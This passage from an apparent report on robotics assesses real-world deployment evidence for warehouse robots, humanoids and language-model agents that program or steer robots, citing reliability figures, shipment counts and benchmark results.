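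Even Amazon's mobile robots, which follow floor markers in areas closed to most staff, need people when something goes wrong. BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines* describes a 2019 MIT project on fallen products and broken-down robots. To reach either safely, workers may have to close a much larger part of the floor, which delays the other robots.

### Amazon's robot arms

Amazon has more than a million robots, but only several thousand are arms that handle products or parcels, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese article citing an interview with the head of Amazon's robotics business. Most of the others move goods around, and many carry whole shelves to workers, who take the products out by hand.

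Amazon developed Vulcan to do some of this handling. One version puts products on shelves, a job that people do more than 14 billion times a year. A worker first checks each product, keeps out liquids and damaged goods, and feeds the rest to three robot cells. Each cell can hold 32 products, so its software can look for a good match between a product and a gap instead of placing whatever comes next. One machine turns the product the right way round, and another pulls aside the elastic bands across the shelf. The main arm makes room with a thin metal plank, and small conveyor belts in its gripper push the product in.

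Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts by Vulcan and found that 85.9% succeeded. In another 9.3%, the robot kept hold of the product and could try again later, so the failure only caused a delay. The remaining 4.8% were defects that somebody had to fix, mostly products dropped on the floor. The robot damaged something in 0.24% of attempts.

In March 2025, the robots stored 224 products an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. At those rates, each robot would cause about a dozen defects an hour. Hudson and colleagues say expanding the system will require a disproportionate effort to reduce defects.

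Robots have improved much more in speed than in first-attempt success. In Amazon's first picking contest, in 2015, the best robot handled about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could handle about 400 (*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, 2016). Amazon's Vulcan robot works at over 90% of human speed but fails on 14% of attempts. Its job is harder, because a warehouse holds more than a million products, compared with a few dozen in the contest.

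The other version of Vulcan takes products off the shelves to fill customers' orders. In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues explain that software first examines photographs of the shelves and sends hard cases to people. They say the system can handle up to 80% of requests and succeeds over 90% of the time.

That rate counts only the requests the robot attempted. BTW Media reports that from January to March 2025, the software assigned Vulcan 6,561 requests. The robot attempted 5,157 and succeeded with 4,690, which is 91% of its attempts but 71% of the requests. If the software had sent a fifth of all requests to people before assigning the rest to Vulcan, the robot would have filled about 57% of the total. Each time Vulcan leaves a request unfilled, a mobile robot must take the shelf to a worker, which adds a trip and can increase congestion.

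Amazon uses Vulcan mainly for the highest and lowest shelves, which are awkward for people to reach, and leaves the middle shelves to staff. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would work 4.5% faster and no longer need stepladders. Amazon plans to expand its use of Vulcan in 2027.

Amazon's Robin arms have an easier job and have done it for longer. They use suction to lift parcels from a pile, then scan them and place them on mobile robots. Suction works well here because gravity holds the other parcels down, whereas a product pulled sideways off a shelf can drag others with it. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes software trained on more than 394,000 picks to choose which parcel to take next. In one comparison, the software raised the success rate from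 95.0% to 96.2%, which cut failures by almost a quarter. Amazon says Robin had made three billion picks in dozens of warehouses by 2024.

### Unloading trailers and folding towels

Stretch, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, unloads boxes from lorry trailers and shipping containers. It lifts boxes of up to about 23 kilograms with suction cups and puts them on a flexible conveyor. An employee drives the robot into the trailer and starts it. Ideally, Stretch then works alone for an hour or two and alerts the employee when it has finished. In practice, it also encounters situations it wasn't designed for, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics Stretch unloads shipping containers for DHL*.

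Published speeds for Stretch vary. In its brochure *A Powerful Helping Hand for the Warehouse* (2026), Boston Dynamics claims that its robot moves 600 to 800 boxes an hour for up to two shifts. DHL Group, a logistics company that uses the robot, gives a maximum of 500. Human Progress quotes a press report that puts one robot in Ohio at about 580, almost twice the human rate. These are company figures or press reports rather than controlled tests, but Stretch probably at least keeps up with a person over a full shift.

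DHL first deployed Stretch robots in 2023 and had ten by June 2025, according to Automated Warehouse's *From case unloading to picking and beyond with DHL and Boston Dynamics*. It has signed a memorandum to add more than 1,000 by 2030. This is only a plan, but DHL probably finds the robots valuable if it wants a hundred times as many after two years of using them.

DYNA's stationary two-armed robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. In February 2026, heise online reported that they run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses. The company designed them to work alongside laundries' existing feeding and folding machines, according to the trade magazine PlanetLaundry. Separating the items is much of the difficulty, because a robot can easily pick up several napkins at once.

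About 2,000 towels (1%) failed the quality check, or around 22 a day across ten clients. The 99% pass rate covers only finished towels, so it doesn't show how often staff had to clear a jam or restart a robot.

DYNA uses a robot foundation model, but laundries can also automate without one. By May 2023, the German start-up Sewts had installed specialised robots that load towels into folding machines, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023). A foundation model is worth the extra effort only if the same robot can easily learn other jobs, such as folding shirts.

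### Under water and in mines

Hydrus, an underwater drone, films pipes, cables and the seabed at depths of up to 300 metres. It costs about $45,000, while competing vehicles cost over $1 million, and its maker claims it cuts the cost of some inspections by up to 75%. The sea is an uncontrolled environment, but small errors matter little because Hydrus only has to pass close enough to film and doesn't touch anything. Its battery lasts two hours, so people have to recover and recharge it between trips.

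Rivière and Denain infer from years of commercial use that such vehicles are well over 99% reliable, but their operators publish no official figures. Continued use is good evidence that inspections are worth paying for, but weaker evidence about the failure rate, since an operator can repeat a failed inspection.

Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines, where they haul loads around the clock with little human oversight. Mining companies can control who enters the site and which routes the trucks take, which is impossible on a public road. The trucks are strong evidence that autonomous machines can do heavy physical work for long periods, though they mostly need to drive rather than manipulate objects.

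### Grades that need changing

Amazon's results suggest that one of Rivière and Denain's two production grades is too high. Their definition of picking and placing requires over 99% reliability with items of widely varying weight and fragility, and they cite Vulcan as a robot that meets it. They base the 99% figure on interviews with roboticists and say that Vulcan rarely needs human help. In early 2025, however, Vulcan failed to fill 29% of the orders assigned to it, and it exceeds 99% only if reliability is measured by avoiding damage.

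Vulcan may have improved since then, but until Amazon publishes better results, "pilot deployment" is the more accurate label. The production grade fits Stretch, but the robot handles only boxes, so it doesn't meet the definition either.

Package handling should have a higher grade than the "validated in lab" that Rivière and Denain gave it. They knew of no real-world deployment and relied on an hour-long demonstration by one of Figure's humanoids, but Robin had already been sorting parcels for years. Unlike Figure's robot, Robin doesn't spread out plastic packages to make their barcodes readable, so the higher grade applies to the simpler job of picking up a parcel, scanning it and moving it on.

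The household grades still look right. π0.7 has made progress with kitchen bins, but not with tying the bag and carrying it outside, and DYNA's commercial work doesn't cover a household's mixed laundry. All ten policies in RoboDojo's physical tests failed to plug in a charger, which supports the low grade for small objects.

Both manipulation jobs in production consist of lifting packages with suction. A sealed box gives the robot a flat surface to grip and protects the contents from small mistakes.

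### What regular use proves

Rivière and Denain conclude that autonomy works where the setting is controlled or forgiving. That claim is circular if "forgiving" just means any place where robots succeed, but Vulcan's results offer some independent support. Amazon controlled almost everything around the robot except the shelves, which it had designed for people, and most of the remaining problems come from those shelves and their contents. Amazon also made the job more forgiving by letting the robot choose where to put each product and try again after most failures.

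Regular use is much stronger evidence of a robot's endurance than a demonstration, because the robot has to keep working for whole shifts, with worn parts and ordinary staff. It is also evidence of economic value, especially when an outside customer pays. Stretch and DYNA have such customers, but Amazon both develops and uses Vulcan, and it doesn't publish what the robots cost or save.

Announcements are much weaker evidence of regular use. In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a robot with several arms for sorting packages, as one of its newest operations technologies. By 25 February 2026, Amazon had stopped using the robot, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon then confirmed that Blue Jay had been a prototype. TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project* says the company had not made this clear at the launch.

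Regular use is also weak evidence that a robot's skills transfer, except to new objects of the same general kind. Vulcan handles products that are new to it, but its hardware can barely move from its station, and it couldn't load a dishwasher. DYNA says its model has worked at a customer's site without any training there (Robotics and Automation News (2025)). That is transfer to a new place, but the task was still folding napkins.

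Most industrial robots follow fixed scripts, so they need no transfer. A robot arm in a car factory may weld the same joint thousands of times, and engineers arrange the production line so that the joint is always in the same place. Factories have already automated many repetitive jobs this way, so some people doubt that more skilful robots would change manufacturing much. The counterargument is that smaller firms can't afford to build a production line around a robot, so a robot that adapted to their existing workplace could open up far more jobs to automation.

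## Humanoid robots in factories and homes

Makers of humanoid robots argue that a machine with roughly human proportions could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. These companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, but most went to shows, laboratories and visitor attractions. The few in factories mainly move parts and boxes, and where companies have published enough detail to check, the robots have done little work.

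### Orders, shipments and working robots

News reports often confuse four counts of robots. Announced robots exist only in plans or contracts, while shipped robots have left the manufacturer. Installed robots are ready for use at a customer's site, and productive robots do work that the customer would otherwise pay for. For example, EcoloAuto's *Toyota ajoute des robots humanoïdes Agility Digit à l’usine de Woodstock* reports that Toyota's assembly plant in Woodstock, Ontario, contracted for seven of Agility's Digit robots. Motorpage's *Toyota «наняла» гуманоидных роботов на свои заводы* reports that only three were working there regularly.

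The largest industrial deals are still plans. The logistics company GXO may use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, but only if trials starting in 2027 meet agreed targets for productivity and safety (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). The British company Humanoid estimates that it will deploy 1,000 to 2,000 robots at the factories of Schaeffler, a German industrial supplier, by 2032. The first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites, one of which will use the robots to handle boxes (TimesLIVE, *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants*). Agility had $300 million in orders when it launched its newest robot (Koetsier, *Agility Launches Digit 5*, 2026), though the robots ordered may not be in use yet.

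### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot sales worldwide in 2025 range from 7,000 to about 18,000. The low figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics, which counted only robots for industrial and professional use, excluding consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The research firm Omdia estimated 13,000 shipments, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* cites a figure of 14,400 for Chinese makers, about 80% of the world total, which implies about 18,000 robots worldwide.

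City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* also gives 18,000 for 2025, but as the Chinese total, and forecasts 62,500 for 2026. Because 18,000 is so close to the world total, the author may have mislabelled world figures as Chinese ones.

The most recent counts for 2026 come from the market research firm Counterpoint Research. Its *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts first-half shipments at just over 22,000 and forecasts more than 50,000 for the year. Makers shipped another 16,000 from July to September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If they ship as many in the last quarter, the year's total will be about 54,000. They would need to ship 24,500 that quarter to reach 62,500, and 52,000 to reach Bank of America's forecast of 90,000.

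Morgan Stanley's forecast of 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026 covers only China, while Counterpoint's forecast of the same number has wider coverage. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again* (2026) reports that the bank began the year expecting 14,000 Chinese shipments, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later to 50,000. The difference in coverage matters little, because Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to a count by Smart Analytics Global, a rival research firm, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The firm counted 19,100 robots in those six months and expects about 60,000 for the year. I-Connect007 reports a forecast of 16,000 from Berg Insight, which shipments had already passed by June according to both Counterpoint and Smart Analytics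 Global.

Makers' targets are less reliable. The Chinese company Agibot, the largest maker, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (于, 2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that it shipped about 14,300 in the first nine months.

Researchers also disagree about what a humanoid is. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) notes that Agibot's total includes robots on wheels, which its rival Unitree objects to counting. The International Federation of Robotics doesn't require a humanoid to have legs.

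### Who buys the robots

In the first half of 2026, about 34% of humanoids went to entertainment and 27% to research or to producing training data, according to Counterpoint's figures in El Diario Web. Another 19% guided visitors or served the public. Only 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics, together about 3,900 robots.

Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint may be describing the same market, though their figures seem to disagree. Smart Analytics Global classes over 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial", and Counterpoint's categories also add up to 70% if "commercial" includes entertainers and guides.

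Even the humanoids that go to industry are mostly still being tested. In December 2026, IT之家 quoted a Counterpoint analyst as saying that deployments in manufacturing and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage, while theme parks and shops were already using humanoids in larger numbers. One Chinese theme-park operator expected to have about 1,000 Agibot robots by the end of the year. Carmakers typically have fewer than a hundred humanoids in their plants, and often fewer than ten, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

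By comparison, customers installed 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. About five million robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026).

### What humanoids have done in factories

Figure's trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, used two robots, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025). They took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 90,000 parts loaded in over 1,250 hours of running time. That is about three parts for each of the 30,000 cars.

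Each cycle covered three parts and was supposed to take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. At that speed, 90,000 parts would take 700 hours. If the 1,250 hours are the total for both robots, they spent the other 550 hours waiting, working more slowly than required or doing something else. Figure aimed to place parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift, but its account doesn't include results for either target.

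BMW Group calls the pilot a success and plans to use the newer Figure 03 to put logistics parts in order for assembly. The company has remained interested despite an interruption after a shorter trial in 2024, when it said the plant had no Figure robots and no definite date for bringing any back.

City News Service reports that ZhaoFeng, a maker of wheel bearings, uses 15 Kuavo robots from Leju Robotics in a Chinese workshop. Each robot loads parts into machines at its own workstation. In about a year, the robots handled more than 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98%. They took 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15.

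At those speeds, loading 60,000 parts takes about 580 to 670 hours, or only about 40 hours over a year for each of 15 robots. One skilled worker could load them all in 250 hours, a little over six weeks of full-time work. Some of the robots may have started late, but the total is still small for what City News Service describes as routine deployment.

The reported running time of about 1,000 hours doesn't change this conclusion. If that is the total for all 15 robots, each ran for an average of about 67 hours. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled an average of only four parts an hour. A 98% success rate also means up to 1,200 failures in 60,000 parts, and somebody has to deal with each one.

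ZhaoFeng could load parts faster with fixed robot arms, some of which need only 10 seconds. According to City News Service, humanoids appeal to smaller manufacturers that often switch products, because a conventional arm can't adapt directly when the tools change. But humanoids need preparation too. The Kuavos couldn't grip the parts steadily at first, and fixing this took about 15,000 practice grasps and repeated changes to the grip force and software.

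At Toyota's Canadian plant, the Digits load and unload containers of parts from an automated tractor. Toyota tested three robots for about a year before agreeing to use seven, so its order is better evidence of their value than one from a new customer. The robots work away from people and link one automated system to another. Digit does similar work at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, where it has moved more than 100,000 containers, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The companies have given totals but not how often people have to help the robots, so it is hard to tell how much labour they save.

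In December 2025, the Chinese battery maker CATL said that humanoid robots from Spirit AI were plugging in test connectors on battery packs with a success rate above 99%, at about the speed of skilled workers. The figure is CATL's own, and the robots repeat one task at a fixed station, whereas the RoboDojo tests in which policies failed to plug in a charger were more varied. In March 2026, another robot maker, Galbot, announced a successful test on CATL's production lines.

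Agibot ran eight robots around the clock for six days on a tablet production line. It claims a 100% success rate for telling good products from faulty ones, but not for handling them. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took one or two weeks. If setup times drop similarly in other factories, the cost of adding robots to a proven task could fall quickly.

Tesla's Optimus has attracted much more attention than its factory work justifies. In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the company's factories were not yet using it in a material way. If Chinese companies made over 97% of the 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, as Smart Analytics Global's figures indicate, then all makers outside China, including Tesla, Figure and Agility, shipped fewer than 600 in total.

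### Humanoids at home

Very few humanoid robots go to homes. The five main uses that Counterpoint lists made up 97.3% of shipments in the first half of 2026. That leaves at most about 600 robots for homes and all other uses combined, unless some of the entertainment robots were for families.

In October 2025, the California company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, a person remotely controlled the robot in every task she saw. Even with a human operator, NEO took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

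Autonomous robots have done better in some developers' tests, such as Figure's trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, but they still fail too often to do chores without supervision.

### Whether hands or control hold robots back

If robots fail mainly because their hands are inadequate, better AI won't solve the problem. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots lack the sense of touch people rely on, and that developers are collecting the wrong data to make up for it. He thinks the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. Brooks has long experience of building robots, but he also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

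Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from huge amounts of data, but that engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what matters to people. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Brooks points out that nobody has developed comparable technology for recording, storing and replaying touch. He concludes that robots can't learn human dexterity just by watching video of people's hands, which is how Figure and Tesla intended to train theirs.

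Brooks describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory to show how much people depend on touch. In the first, a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. In the second, her fingertips are numbed with an anaesthetic, and the task takes her about four times as long. She fumbles repeatedly and fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

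The woman did eventually light the match, so the experiment shows that touch makes people faster and more reliable, not that the task requires it. For a factory, though, taking four times as long may be as bad as failing. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has an office job. Brooks replied that her dexterity falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires.

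Robots could also use other sensors to make up for missing touch, much as self-driving cars add lidar and radar to cameras. The interviewer raises this possibility in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Brooks doesn't reject such sensors. He told another reader that he objects to training with ordinary video alone, a much narrower claim than his essay's title suggests.

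Cotra thinks control is a bigger problem than robots' bodies, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Lee sees the body as a bigger obstacle than Cotra does. He says robots can dance because dancing is mostly a matter of physics, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

Researchers can test these views through teleoperation. If a person can do a task by operating the robot remotely, its hands are good enough for that task, and a policy that fails at it with the same hands has a control problem. RoboDojo's physical tests support Cotra's view, because expert operators succeeded at every task with the same arms.

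Brooks's claim is about learning, so this result doesn't refute it. A teleoperator can often judge by sight how heavy or slippery a cup will be after a lifetime of touching things, but a network trained on video has no touch data to learn this from. RoboDojo's operators therefore showed that a robot's hands could do the tasks, but not that a policy could learn them without touch data. The best evidence against Brooks comes from policies that learned such tasks from camera images, like the policies Physical Intelligence used to turn a key and spread peanut butter.

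When a teleoperator fails, the cause is harder to identify because the problem may be the controls rather than the hands. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, who designed the robot challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted, as saying that operators struggle to do more with robot fingers than open and close them. They also lack a good standard way to feel forces at the robot's wrists. From watching videos, Holson guesses that such robots are accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels but not for fitting small parts together. NEO's slow work at the dishwasher could be due to its hands, its controls or both.

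Some failures clearly come from the hands. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit in a shirt sleeve, which no policy could have fixed. Brooks says that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use, which is why factories still rely on suction cups and simple two-fingered grippers.

Control is probably the main limit on the tasks that researchers test today, but they usually choose tasks that suit their robots. As control policies improve, hands may become the main limit on a wider range of work. Researchers could find out how much work current hands can do by having skilled teleoperators attempt tasks picked at random from real jobs.

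Testing Brooks's claim would require training policies on equal amounts of data with and without touch. A group at MIT has built a device that could supply the data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres from their own, and moves the robot's fingers by moving theirs. Sensors record what the robot hand touches, while the wearer feels the forces on its joints. If policies learned much faster from these recordings than from video, developers would have good reason to collect touch data.

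City News Service reports that funding for complete humanoids and their joints fell in 2026, while more money went to robot hands, touch sensors and AI models.

### Batteries, wear and repair

Batteries are becoming less of an obstacle in factories. Agility says its new Digit 5 recharges in nine minutes and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kilograms (Loupia, 2026, *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde*). With that charging time, a robot would be available 93% of the time if it ran for two hours between charges, and 87% if it ran for one.

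There is less evidence about wear. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure's robots. It has to fit three directions of movement into a small space without overheating. Figure removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist of its next model to make it more reliable. The company calls hardware failures minimal but doesn't say how many there were. The whole trial came to only about 625 hours per robot, or four months of 40-hour weeks. ZhaoFeng's robots may have run for only a tenth as long, which is far too little to show whether their joints would last for years.

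Agility reports 65,000 hours of operation across its robots, so it should have much better data on wear. To judge a robot's running cost, a customer would need to know how often it breaks down, how long repairs take and what the parts cost.

Lee argues that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would be uneconomic even if it could do everything a person can. Starship's delivery robot is a much simpler machine, essentially a box on wheels. Six years after Lee first saw it working well, the company had grown, but its robots were still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance, reliability and low profit margins were among the causes, though he isn't sure. Deployment is another expense, and Agility executives have said it can cost more than buying the robot.

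### Safety near people

Most industrial robots can stop safely when something goes wrong, but a two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power. Brooks adds that today's humanoids keep their balance with stiff joints and powerful motors. If one falls while correcting its balance, its metal legs can swing fast enough to injure someone badly. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot.

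Small humanoids are a poor guide to the danger of larger ones. For robots with the same proportions, mass rises with the cube of height, so a robot twice as tall weighs eight times as much. Brooks uses this factor of eight for the energy involved, but a fall releases even more. The energy is mgh, where m is the robot's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and h is the height its centre of mass falls. Since h also rises in proportion to the robot's height, the energy rises with the fourth power of height, or 16 times for a robot twice as tall.

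Factories can avoid the risk by keeping humanoids and people apart, as Toyota does. But this removes much of the advantage of a human shape, because the customer must set aside space for the robot and could often use a fixed arm or a wheeled machine there instead. Keeping them apart is also impractical in a home. Wheels reduce the danger of falls, and Brooks expects most future "humanoids" to have them. Agibot and Galbot already sell wheeled models for industry, though these models can't climb stairs.

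A commenter from Agility, replying to Brooks's essay, called the company's plan to make a robot safe enough to work among people within 24 months conservative. About a year later, Agility launched Digit 5, which it says can work beside warehouse and factory staff without barriers. Long use in busy workplaces, with published records of falls and injuries, would be much better evidence of safety than the launch.

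## Experiments on AI systems that direct robots or people

A digital agent with no physical skill can still get physical work done if it can operate a robot's controls or tell a person what to do. In experiments since 2025, agents have become very quick at getting unfamiliar robots running, but they still fail often when the robot has to touch things precisely. There is less evidence about directing people, and the best comes from a trial of the models available in mid-2025.

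### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day trying to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. Four, chosen at random, worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and the other four worked without it (*Project Fetch*, 2025). The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

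Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude rejected the easiest method too early and struggled for a long time before the organisers gave it a hint. It was faster at writing a program to steer the robot, but the program was harder to use. The team with Claude wrote nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

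Two teams are too few for a reliable estimate of the benefit. The hint probably made the difference smaller, but the choice of participants may have made it larger. All eight used Claude every day at work, so the team working without it had lost a familiar tool.

Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously. Before the experiment, the organisers tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

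Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) ran a second phase of *Project Fetch* with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds on the four programming tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

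These were mostly software tasks, such as reading sensor data and detecting a ball in a camera image. None required the model to work out how the robot should move its legs. Opus 4.7 failed when the robot had to push the ball. It could get the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The volunteers had done this by hand with the manufacturer's controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task.

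### Finding the way around a building

Moving through a building requires no grasping, so it is a better test of whether language models can plan for a robot. In 2025 they planned badly. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a wheeled robot without arms. A model could tell the robot to drive, turn, take a photograph, go to a point on a map or send a message. The six tasks all involved delivering butter, and included finding packages at the entrance, working out which one held the butter, and waiting until the customer had taken it.

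Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a 40% success rate, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Each model had only 30 runs, so the top two were one success apart. Three people operated the robot remotely with the same tools, without being told the tasks or the layout in advance. They averaged 95%, and the gap between them and the models is far too large to be chance.

Many of the failures had little to do with movement. In one task, the customer had left the place marked on the map, and no model detected this and asked where to go. Models also tended to return to the charging dock before anyone had taken the butter. On long routes, they picked points in a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 60% of these routes, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because its failed attempts happened to move the robot around a corner.

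Newer models do better when given help. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models a simulated four-legged robot with a ready-made walking policy, so the models only had to choose its speed and direction. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. Telling the models which way the robot was facing improved results in every set-up the team tested. But when the team asked models to guide a real robot once around an office corridor, all of them failed because they missed turns or acted as if they had turned when they hadn't.

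Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested 15 models on programming a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs, which had also run Butter-Bench, divided the job into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. Its staff wrote a reference program for each part with the help of coding agents, and a model passed if its program did at least as well. In ten simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 passed four of the five parts at least once, but its average result met that standard on only three.

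It did worst at building the map, reaching about 47% of the reference score. On a real drone, Fable 5's program followed a person more closely than the reference program did, but it couldn't fly from one room to another. In one attempt, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew towards it. When following someone, the drone can correct its course with every new camera image, whereas a mistake in the map affects every later step. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect the whole job to become feasible suddenly once a model can build the map. That is plausible for this office, but they tested only one floor plan, with slow flight and few people.

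### Moving an arm

Language models do much worse when they have to choose each small movement of a robot arm. Berman and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-style kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received new images and readings from force sensors in the gripper. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5% across models, while developers report over 95% for good robot policies on LIBERO. Newer models touched and grasped the right object more often than older ones, but they usually failed later in the task.

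The difficulty was partly in locating objects. The team added a marker that the model could move across the camera image to learn which object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

The models did far better when they supervised a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace. On the standard tasks, every combination still did worse than MolmoAct alone because the language models rejected some good proposals. Mythos Preview interfered more than Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and had a lower success rate. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of attempts and several other models succeeded occasionally. A supervisor is therefore useful mainly when the VLA meets something unfamiliar, and only if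 the supervisor can recognize those situations.

Speed is also an obstacle for legged robots. Keeping one upright in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but the models gave one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Even when Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models worked, no model got a humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. Slow models are much closer to being usable for an arm fixed to a table, because it can stay still between commands.

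### Writing the robot's programs

An agent can write a program to control a robot instead of choosing every movement itself. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this approach depends on components that people have already written. Twelve models wrote programs for seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Some versions of the test supplied commands for whole actions, while others supplied only basic functions, such as finding an object's outline in an image or calculating the joint angles for a given hand position. The models succeeded less often when they had fewer ready-made commands.

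No model given only the basic functions and a single attempt matched programs written by seven of the paper's authors, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. The people had an advantage, since they could test and debug their programs first. The models did better when they could read their program's output and write more code during the same trial. Adding camera images to this feedback made them perform worse, but adding a written description of what had changed in the scene helped.

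By September 2026, agents were writing such components themselves. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 to write most of the tools. Each tool carries out a complete motion, such as picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere. A second agent looked at the scene, chose a tool, specified where to use it and looked again. Four agents made 25 attempts each on five simulated RoboDojo tasks. For comparison, the same agents controlled the arms directly by choosing where the fingertips should go next.

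| Tasks | Direct control | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 18% | 53% |
| Swapping blocks | 0% | 95% |
| The other four | 22.5% | 42.5% |

Much of the improvement comes from the block-swapping task, and part of the solution was already in the tools, which included a procedure designed for that kind of task. For one of the pouring tasks, the team wrote a new tool after a first round of tests and then repeated the attempts. It developed this tool on different starting scenes, but a customer with a new task would also have to wait for this kind of revision.

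In a cleaner comparison, two of the agents used the same tools in two ways. They succeeded 24% of the time when they wrote a complete program in advance, and 56% of the time when they decided what to do next after each motion. Much of the benefit therefore comes from looking at the result of each step, which people do without thinking.

A human operator using these tools succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, while the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 15. Mistakes in reading the scene and deciding where to act probably explain most of the gap, although the human also had a graphical interface.

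Agents may have an advantage over learned policies in unfamiliar surroundings. Ge and colleagues report that when RoboDojo randomises the layout of a scene, learned policies typically keep 12% to 16% of their usual success rate. GPT-6 Astra, using a different set of tools, kept 87%. One likely reason is that agents don't rely on memorised positions.

These systems are also slow. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 9.4 minutes per attempt with Ge and colleagues' tools and 13.8 minutes without them. Ge and colleagues also cite an independent test on real robot arms, in which GPT-6 Astra placed a block correctly in 19 of 20 trials, taking an average of 2.5 minutes each. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, and a block is among the easiest objects to grasp.

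### What agents lose when they can't start again

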